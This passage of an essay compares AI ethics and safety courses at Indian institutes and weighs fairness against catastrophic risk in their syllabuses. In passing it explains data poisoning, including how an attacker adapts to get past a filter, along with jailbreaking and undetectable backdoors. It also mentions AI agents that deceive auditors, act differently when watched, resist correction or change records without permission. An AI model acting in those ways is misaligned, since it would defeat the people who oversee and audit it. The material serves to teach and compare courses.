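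The policy lectures list the "EU Act", the "DDPA Act" and "US Presidential Elections". The second is presumably India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The third looks like a mistake for "US presidential declaration", the phrase in the outlines of the NPTEL course and the Madras course for managers. This suggests that Kanpur borrowed material too.

The proposal exists in two versions, both titled *Proposal for a New Course*, with the same lectures but different audiences. Chowdhury put his version forward through the computer science department, with no prerequisite. The course would be compulsory for undergraduates in the new Department of Intelligent Systems and an elective for computer science undergraduates and for postgraduates in both departments. It would run more than once a year if enough students wanted it. Saha, who heads the new department, submitted the other version on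 12 May 2026. It keeps the compulsory role, drops the elective option, adds Fundamentals of Data Engineering as a prerequisite and plans to offer the course once a year.

This change would greatly reduce the number of students who hear about alignment. *Finding a Corner for Intelligence*, an article in the student newspaper Vox Populi, reports that the new department admitted 31 BTech students in 2026. Both versions also say the course is compulsory for students taking the subject as a second major or a minor, but IIT Kanpur's *IS template* doesn't include it in either programme. The institute has postponed both programmes until the department has more staff.

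The Senate had not approved the course by late June 2026. Vox Populi reports that the department had sent five of its seven new courses for review and that four had passed. "Ethics of AI" was still under discussion, partly because the humanities department already offers a similar course. The approval lines on both versions are blank. IIT Kanpur's *Minutes of the 11th Meeting of the Senate Postgraduate Committee* (2026) record ten course approvals on 20 July, including one from Intelligent Systems but not this course. The omission is weak evidence that the course was still unapproved, because a separate committee handles undergraduate courses. IIT Kanpur's *Department of Intelligent Systems* already lists IS301 as a new compulsory course, but the department's degree page calls its templates tentative and subject to Senate approval.

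Vox Populi found it unclear whether the new course would be technical or closer to the one in humanities. The lecture list suggests it will be mostly technical. Half of the lectures are on the basics, alignment and transparency, and students will write code, so the overlap with a humanities course should be small. The booklet summary doesn't help the department's case for the course, since a course on removing bias sounds much more like one that already exists.

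The first BTech students started in August, and IS301 is scheduled for their fifth semester, in 2028 (IIT Kanpur, 2026). It will count for 3 of the 406 to 412 credits they need to graduate, compared with 12 for the introductory machine learning course.

The department has also considered refusing its students credit for any course that overlaps by more than 40 per cent with one they must take. If the institute enforced such a rule, a brief compulsory survey could stop some students from getting credit for a longer course on the same subject. The department should exempt ethics and safety electives, because students can't learn much about alignment in 150 minutes.

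### Safety as defence at IIT Bombay

Arjun Bhagoji's course at IIT Bombay, DS606, is for research students, though undergraduates in their third year or above may attend. The schedule (Bhagoji 2026, *Advances in Safety-Critical Machine Learning*) has 26 classes of 90 minutes. Fourteen are on attacks and robustness, five on privacy, and six on what he calls data and user protection, which includes unlearning, watermarking and interpretability. The remaining class is on fairness, which takes up nine hours at Palakkad.

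The course starts with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Some attacks, like the planted stop signs that Hyderabad students study, are meant to stay hidden until a trigger appears. Others are meant to make the model worse for everyone.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers who repaid, with an average monthly income of Rs 30,000, and 100 who defaulted, with an average of Rs 10,000. It sets its minimum income halfway between the two averages, at Rs 20,000. A rival secretly adds 25 fake defaulters to the records, each with an income of Rs 50,000. The defaulters' average rises to Rs 18,000 and the minimum to Rs 24,000, so the lender turns away good customers, who may go to the rival.

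The lender could delete any defaulter with an income above Rs 40,000 as implausible. But a rival who knows about the filter can give the fake defaulters incomes of Rs 39,000 each, and the minimum still rises to Rs 22,900. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, one of Bhagoji's readings, is about attackers who adapt this way. A better defence is to replace the average with the median, the income of the middle defaulter. The number of fakes still matters, but making them richer doesn't raise the median. A later class covers research on extending this idea to data with thousands of measurements per person, which is much harder.

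Federated learning gives attackers another opportunity because the central server never sees the training data. A dishonest hospital could send false changes to the model, and the server would have to detect them from the numbers alone. Bhagoji spends two classes on this problem.

Differential privacy, which has its own class in March, also gives some protection against poisoning because it limits how much any single record can change the result. The limit weakens quickly as the number of fake records grows. With 25 of them, the probability of a given result can change by a factor of up to e^(25ε), which is about 12 if ε = 0.1 but about 72 billion if ε = 1, too large to give any protection.

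A reading from the privacy module is about a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, partly from patients' genes. The researchers found that someone with access to the model and a few facts about a patient could infer some of the patient's genetic markers. Differential privacy could prevent this, but only with enough noise to make the doses worse and raise the risk of strokes and bleeding.

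Two classes in early February are labelled "Safety Alignment", one of them shared with adversarial training. They follow two classes on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Given that order, alignment presumably means the training that produces the refusals, and the question is how well that training holds up against a determined user. The schedule doesn't include the argument about loss of control, in which the threat comes from the AI system itself.

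One poisoning paper does come close to it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. This should worry anyone who hopes to rule out deception by testing a model's answers, though a backdoor that an expert designs to be undetectable is much harder to find than a bad habit a model picks up in training.

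The readings for the last class include Fawkes and Glaze, tools for poisoning attacks by the people whom responsible AI courses aim to protect. The tools make tiny changes to people's photographs or artists' pictures before the images are posted online, so that a company that trains on them without permission gets a worse facial recognition system or a poorer imitation of the artist's style.

### Learning by playing a part

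After the opening classes, students present most of the research themselves in 15 sessions, and Bhagoji assigns them roles:

- The **positive reviewer** argues that a conference should accept the paper.
- The **negative reviewer** argues that it should reject it.
- The **archaeologist** finds an older paper that influenced this one and a newer one that cites it, and looks out for later work that contradicts it.
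- The **academic researcher** proposes a project that is possible only because the paper exists.
- The **visitor from the past**, a researcher from the early 2000s, explains what is surprising about the results.

Two students present each paper, one as the positive reviewer and the other as the negative reviewer. Presentations count for 40 per cent of the marks, the final project for 30, participation for 20 and attendance for 10. A publishable project earns full marks.

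The format suits a subject in which a defence proposed in one paper is often defeated in the next. On 10 April the readings included the paper that introduced LIME. For the next class, students read *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which proves that popular methods, including SHAP, can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. Kerala's syllabus presents SHAP and LIME as tools to learn, while Bhagoji's students also have to argue about whether to trust them. The course also stays current because the archaeologist has to look for newer work every time. But the format needs a small class that can already read research papers, so it would be hard to copy in a college where students have no background in machine learning.

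Arpit Agarwal, also at IIT Bombay, taught a broader course on human-centred AI from January to May 2025. Agarwal (2025) scheduled two classes on alignment and two on fairness, along with privacy, red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), governance and audits. He began with alignment, as a problem of learning from pairwise comparisons, and followed it with two classes on crowdsourcing (collecting judgements from many people online). This order lets students learn how a chatbot's reward depends on its labellers, then ask who the labellers are and how far to rely on them.

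## How the courses divide their time, and the arguments about it

Indian teachers describe their courses in different units. IIT Palakkad counts hours, IIT Kanpur counts lectures and IIT Delhi counts weeks, while IIT Kharagpur publishes only lists of headings. The simplest way to compare the courses is to keep each one's units and sort the material into six groups of subjects.

In the table below, each unit goes in the group that covers most of its listed topics, and each topic goes in the same group for every course. Units that range across several groups, such as general surveys of risks or principles, count as "background and mixed". For example, Saha's *Ethics in AI* has two lectures on toxicity, bias, goal misspecification, adversarial attacks and jailbreaking, and no single group covers most of those topics. Case studies of AI in places like hospitals and courts are grouped with fairness,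 because responsible AI courses mostly use them to teach it. Where a teacher gives one block of time to several headings, the time is split equally among them.

| Course (total units) | Fairness, inclusion, privacy, law | Robustness, security | Interpret-ability | Alignment methods | AGI, catastrophic risk | Background and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT Hyderabad (5 modules) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
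| NPTEL (12 weeks) | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| IIT Kharagpur, ethics (15 headings) | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IIT Kharagpur, safety (17 headings) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| IIT Delhi (13 weeks) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| IIT Kanpur, proposed (14 lectures) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| IIT Palakkad (42 hours) | 27 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Kerala's technical university (36 hours) | 26 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
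| IIT Bombay, Bhagoji (26 classes) | 8 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only three of the nine courses have a separate unit on catastrophic risk, and Kumaraguru teaches two of them. The third is at Kharagpur, where the unit is a single heading on superalignment. Delhi's count of zero slightly understates its coverage, since Keswani's students read the argument about power seeking during their two weeks on alignment.

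Alignment methods and catastrophic risk together take up 35 per cent of the headings in Kharagpur's safety course, 21 per cent of the lectures at Kanpur, 20 per cent of the modules at Hyderabad, 15 per cent of the weeks at Delhi and 11 per cent of the NPTEL course. They take up 8 per cent of the Bombay course and none of the other three. The topic group that includes fairness takes up more than half of each of four courses.

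That group is also the broadest, which exaggerates the imbalance. Of the 27 hours at IIT Palakkad, nine are on fairness and bias and nine are on privacy, and interpretability also gets nine. At Delhi, fairness itself gets two of thirteen weeks, as many as alignment. The other five weeks in the group cover causation and what people can do about a decision that rejects them, human oversight and participation, and social welfare. All three of Kanpur's lectures in the group are about policy and regulation.

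### What the table can't show

Counting the topics a course lists can misstate how much class time each one gets. Kumaraguru and colleagues listed "Privacy & Fairness in AI" under a single heading but gave it two weeks. The fairness group has 7 of the 27 headings in their plan, or 26 per cent, but 38 per cent of the weeks. Catastrophic risk gets about 11 per cent by either count, so that figure is fairly solid. The Kharagpur figures are based on headings alone and could be off by more, because "Basics of Transformers" might take one class or six.

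Plans also change during a term, as Keswani's did when robustness moved back a week. Two of the NPTEL course's twelve weeks went to discussions that could have covered any topic. Kerala's university seems to have adapted Palakkad's syllabus, so the nine rows don't represent nine separate decisions, and Kerala's zero for alignment adds little evidence that Indian academics in general consider the subject unnecessary.

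The biggest limitation is that students can learn about these subjects in other courses. One IIT Kanpur outline for a reinforcement learning course gives six of its 28 lectures to learning from people's preferences and eight to language models, including four alignment algorithms. A student who takes it will learn much more about alignment methods than the proposed compulsory ethics course could teach in three lectures. At Hyderabad, Kumaraguru similarly leaves fairness to a colleague. Catastrophic risk is different, because a machine learning course can teach preference training without covering what happens if it fails in a very capable system.

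### Where the list of principles came from

The NPTEL course teaches eight principles of responsible AI. *Responsible AI-Tour*, IIT Madras' brochure for the managers' course, lists the first seven in the same order. *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025) sets out the eight principles proposed in the draft report on AI governance that the electronics and IT ministry published in January 2025. Seven of them match the NPTEL course's, again in the same order.

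The table compares these lists with two other official Indian ones. The last column gives the nearest wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. A number in brackets is the item's place in its own list.

| NPTEL course, 2024 | Government draft, January 2025 | NITI Aayog, 2021 | Final guidelines, November 2025 | Nearest OECD or UNESCO wording |
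|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency (5) | Understandable by Design (6) | OECD: transparency and explainability |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability (6) | Accountability (5) | OECD: accountability |
| Safety, robustness and reliability | Safety, reliability and robustness | Safety and reliability (1) | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability (7) | OECD: robustness, security and safety |
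| Privacy and security | Privacy and security | Privacy and security (4) | None | UNESCO: right to privacy, and data protection |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Equality (2); inclusivity and non-discrimination (3) | Fairness and Equity (4) | UNESCO: fairness and non-discrimination |
| Human-centred values | Human-centred values and "do no harm" | Positive human values (7) | People First (2) | OECD, 2019: human-centred values and fairness |
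| Inclusive and sustainable development | Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Partly in 3 | Partly in 4 and 7 | OECD: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Interpretability | Digital by design governance | None | None | OECD: transparency and explainability |

The match with the January draft is unlikely to be a coincidence. Seven headings can go in 5,040 orders, so two random arrangements would almost never be the same. The order also doesn't come from the OECD, which starts with inclusive growth and ends with accountability, or from NITI Aayog, which starts with safety.

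The courses can't have copied the published draft either, because they came first. The ministry set up the subcommittee on 9 November 2023, the managers' course first ran in May 2024, the NPTEL course began that July, and the draft came out in January 2025. But Ravindran, who taught both courses, also headed the subcommittee, according to a briefing by USISPF (2025), a forum for American and Indian businesses. He had been working on the draft for about six months when he first taught the managers. He may have used the committee's working list in his teaching, or brought his teaching list to the committee.

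Most of the wording is older than either. CeRAI's page on responsible AI policy lists the OECD and UNESCO principles, and his team had contributed to NITI Aayog's 2021 papers, so it knew all three sets. The Indian lists kept the phrase "human-centred values" from the OECD's 2019 principles, although the OECD's May 2024 update changed the corresponding heading to "Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy".

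Most likely, then, the individual principles came from common sources and their arrangement came from one person or team. A third document with the same order could also explain the match. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that commented on the draft, notes that the subcommittee also tried to align its work with NASSCOM, India's software industry association.

The agreement between the course and the government's draft isn't independent support for either. The list is also out of date as policy. According to LexisNexis, the final guidelines of November 2025 dropped much of the OECD and NITI Aayog groundwork. Privacy no longer has its own principle in MeitY's seven sutras. Ravindran, one of the course's teachers, headed the committee that wrote the final guidelines too, so students on the 2026 rerun study principles that he has since helped to replace.

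Two criticisms of the January draft would make good class discussions. The Internet Governance Project saw little value in general principles without evidence about the problems AI causes in particular settings. Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025), in *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations*, objected to "digital by design governance", the one principle with no counterpart in the course. They argued that because many Indians are offline, rules that work mainly through technology could exclude people on a large scale. They cited a land records programme in Andhra Pradesh that used blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

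The lists also help explain the zeros in the first table, because none of them has a principle about loss of control. The final guidelines come closest, with a "People First" principle that calls for meaningful human control. A lecturer who plans a course around official principles will therefore cover fairness, privacy and transparency thoroughly but have no obvious place for power seeking. Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar avoided this problem by teaching AGI outside the list.

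### Harms already felt in India should come first

Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab helped launch a research network on AI safety in the Global South at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), she said AI was spreading rapidly into critical sectors in countries with weak institutions and deep inequality, where it could do great good or great damage. She added that organisations from those countries still have too little say in how the world makes AI safe.

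Her concern leads to a strong argument that an hour of teaching in India may do more good if it goes to fairness rather than alignment. An Indian engineering graduate is far more likely to adapt a model for a bank or a state health department than to train one of the world's most capable models. In that job, a person who knows to ask for error rates by language can prevent harm within weeks. Few people elsewhere will do this work, since a researcher in California is unlikely to notice that a speech system fails in Santali or that a surname reveals caste. Alignment already has well-funded research groups abroad. The evidence Sambasivan and colleagues collected on how badly American methods transfer strengthens the case.

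Others see talk of catastrophe as a distraction. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), an American research group, recounts the criticism that "speculative" existential risk drew attention away from regulating real harms to privacy, fairness and transparency. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes the debate about existential risk as centred on the Global North. It argues that the North's extraction from the Global South may already be creating economic, military and environmental hazards of an existential scale for people in the South. If so, courses on present harms already cover catastrophic risk.

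Ravindran's position is milder. In notes to a June 2026 interview, the Carnegie Endowment reports his view that the New Delhi summit deliberately did not lead with existential risk, though more than 60 per cent of its events dealt with safety, trust and cross-border collaboration. Like a course title, that figure doesn't show which risks were covered, because a session on trust could be about deepfakes, bias or loss of control.

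People who want more on catastrophic risk have two good replies. One is that putting present harms first justifies giving them the most time, but doesn't justify leaving catastrophic risk out. Palakkad could move three hours from its fairness group to loss of control and still have 24 left. A student probably learns more from a first hour on why an agent might resist correction than from a tenth hour on correcting biased data.

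The other reply is that attention to future harms doesn't always crowd out present ones. In an essay on the summits, the AI Now Institute (2026) observes that the 2023 meeting in Britain, which put bioweapons and killer robots first, provoked a heated debate about existing harms. The institute's scepticism of the summits makes this evidence more useful. The point applies only partly to the classroom, because a 42-hour course can't expand as public debate can, so time for a new topic has to come from the others.

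### Catastrophic risk deserves far more time

When Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, welcomed the November 2025 guidelines, he said that people now describe AGI as "just two years away", according to Telecom Live's *Govt committee lays down guidelines for AI governance in India*. He was repeating a forecast, not endorsing it. If the forecast were right, AGI would arrive in late 2027, while Kerala's first students were taking the new elective and before any Kanpur student had reached the compulsory ethics course. Even if AGI arrived ten years later than forecast, those students would still be in their thirties.

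In ISB's *Who Should Decide When AI Is Too Risky?* (July 2026), Vandith Pamuru, who teaches information systems at the Indian School of Business, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He also discusses the limits of leaving oversight to the companies that develop them. He isn't writing about syllabuses, but both points bear on them. If progress speeds up, a syllabus that a university revises every few years will fall further behind. If the companies can't be relied on to check themselves, other people will need to be trained to check them.

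The strategic version of the argument should appeal even to people who don't expect AGI. NatStrat (2026), an Indian think tank, contrasts the major powers' use of AI for scientific discovery and strategic dominance with India's strategy, which remains centred on social inclusion. The most capable models are concentrated in two countries, neither of which is India. Indian banks and ministries that use those models need engineers who can test them for behaviour that the supplier missed or chose not to disclose.

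Advocates often support the case with a calculation. At a summit session described in Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways*, a speaker defined risk as a combination of how likely a bad outcome is and how severe it would be:

expected harm = probability × number of people harmed

If a biased lending model has a 90 per cent chance of wrongly refusing loans to 10,000 people this year, the expected number of people harmed is 9,000. If an AI catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of harming 100 million Indians this year, the expected number is 10,000, about the same, though each of them would presumably be harmed much more than someone refused a loan.

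The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to the catastrophe. At one in 1,000, the catastrophe is eleven times as important as the lending model, and at one in a million it hardly matters. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI. The calculation also leaves out how much teaching would change each risk. An engineer who has learned about bias might halve the harm from the lending model, while one more student who understands instrumental convergence will probably change the chance of a global catastrophe very little.

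Advocates can answer that the students who matter most are the few who go on to do research, through programmes like SPAR and MATS, and that nobody can identify them in advance. They can also argue that not knowing the probability is a reason to train people to study it. I don't think either answer justifies "far more" time in every course, but together they make a good case for giving the subject some time.

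They also get unexpected support from Mohandas and colleagues, whose main worry is exclusion. The January draft proposed a database of AI incidents to guide the government's response to risk. Mohandas and colleagues objected that an incident has, by definition, already hurt somebody, and asked for risk assessment before deployment. They were thinking of cases like a biased denial of health insurance, but their reasoning applies more strongly to a harm so large that there might be no chance to learn from it.

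How much Palakkad would have to cut from other topics depends on how much more time "far more" means. It would need about eight hours to match Hyderabad's one module in five, which is nearly all the time it now gives to either privacy or fairness. It would need between four and five hours to match the NPTEL course's 11 per cent, and it could free those by shortening the case studies and the introduction. People who put present harms first have good reason to resist the larger change but less reason to resist the smaller one, provided the college has a lecturer who can teach the subject as an argument with weak points and not as science fiction.

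### One course can teach both

Keswani gives the best theoretical reason for a single course. In his outline for IIT Delhi, he treats discrimination and misalignment as the same kind of problem, arising when AI tools interact with individuals and institutions such as courts and hospitals. He writes that finding either requires understanding both the inner workings of the tools and the social dynamics of the people they affect, so on his view a course on only one of the two subjects teaches it badly.

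Indian researchers have also begun to classify social risks, such as linguistic bias, together with "frontier" risks that are hard to observe, such as AI systems that seek power. The second Digital Watch account describes ASTRA, a database that covers both, with 37 types of AI risk adapted to India. Its developers noticed that foreign frameworks often miss problems like linguistic diversity and poor connectivity. A lecturer could use the database to outline a term's course.

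The two subjects also share methods. Suppose a state government runs an AI agent that answers questions about pensions and can update records, and one conversation in a hundred is in Santali. If an auditor reads 500 conversations chosen at random, only about five will be in Santali, too few to show whether the answers are worse in that language. If the agent also changes a record without permission once in every 1,000 conversations, the chance that the auditor sees no example is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. In both cases, the auditor should read more of the conversations where trouble is likely, by picking 250 in Santali and checking every conversation in which a record changed.

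An alignment specialist would object that this exercise leaves out the hard problem of deceptive agents. The auditor assumes that the logs are accurate and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking, and a deceptive agent would break both assumptions. Someone who works on exclusion would object that better sampling doesn't address whether the state should have replaced its pension clerks. Both objections are fair, and a good joint course would use the exercise to introduce them.

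Of the joint courses, the NPTEL course and Kanpur's proposal each cover half of the alignment problem. The NPTEL course explains why people worry about AGI but has no unit on how developers train models to follow human preferences. Kanpur's covers the training methods but not the reasons for worry, and it will teach very little on fairness. Delhi's course comes closest to teaching both subjects properly, but its students need to know statistics and optimisation already.

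The less familiar subject could also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Carnegie India (2026) traces how the summits' focus moved from existential risk in Britain to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. Ahead of the 2027 summit in Switzerland, Digital Futures Lab and its partners plan a Global South AI Safety Report that will identify harms specific to local contexts. That work is valuable and can reasonably be called "safety", but a lecturer could now fill a whole AI safety course with it and never mention loss of control. A joint syllabus therefore needs to set a minimum number of hours for each subject.

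### What evidence bears on the dispute

The NPTEL course by Kumaraguru and colleagues shows that a joint course can attract students. Certificates from its July–October 2025 run carry the number 5,335, which is probably how many learners earned one. If so, more people passed in 2025 than registered for the exam in 2024. The certificates give separate scores for assignments and the exam but not for each topic, so they can't show whether anyone understood both halves of the course. Tan and colleagues' end-of-course survey doesn't answer that question either.

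Evidence about learning would have to come from testing what students can do. Kharagpur is well placed to run such a test because Mukherjee teaches both of its courses. At the start and end of term, he could give each class the same small model with two hidden faults, a bias against one group and a badly chosen reward, and count how many students find each. If the ethics students found the bad reward nearly as often as the safety students did, separate courses would matter less than they seem to. Students choose which course to take, so the classes may differ from the outset, and the comparison would need the scores from the start of term.

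NPTEL has enough learners to run a proper experiment. It could randomly assign half of them an extra assignment on alignment and the other half one on fairness, then ask everyone the same exam questions on both subjects. With 2,500 people in each half, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points in the share who answer a question correctly.

The case for putting present harms first assumes that most graduates will adapt and run systems that others built, so where they end up working matters too. Kumaraguru and colleagues name TCS, Wipro, Infosys, Microsoft, Amazon and Uber among the companies that would be interested in their course. The first three mostly build and run software for clients, which fits the assumption. But the list reflects the teachers' expectations in 2024 and doesn't show who hired their students.

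Employers seem to use some of these skills already. The Centre for Internet and Society surveyed Indian healthcare in early 2024, and Mohandas and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the healthcare institutions and 64 per cent of the technology companies audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. Those answers support the nine hours Palakkad gives to privacy. They don't show whether the same organisations check their models for bias, or whether anyone on staff could stop an AI agent that was changing patients' records.
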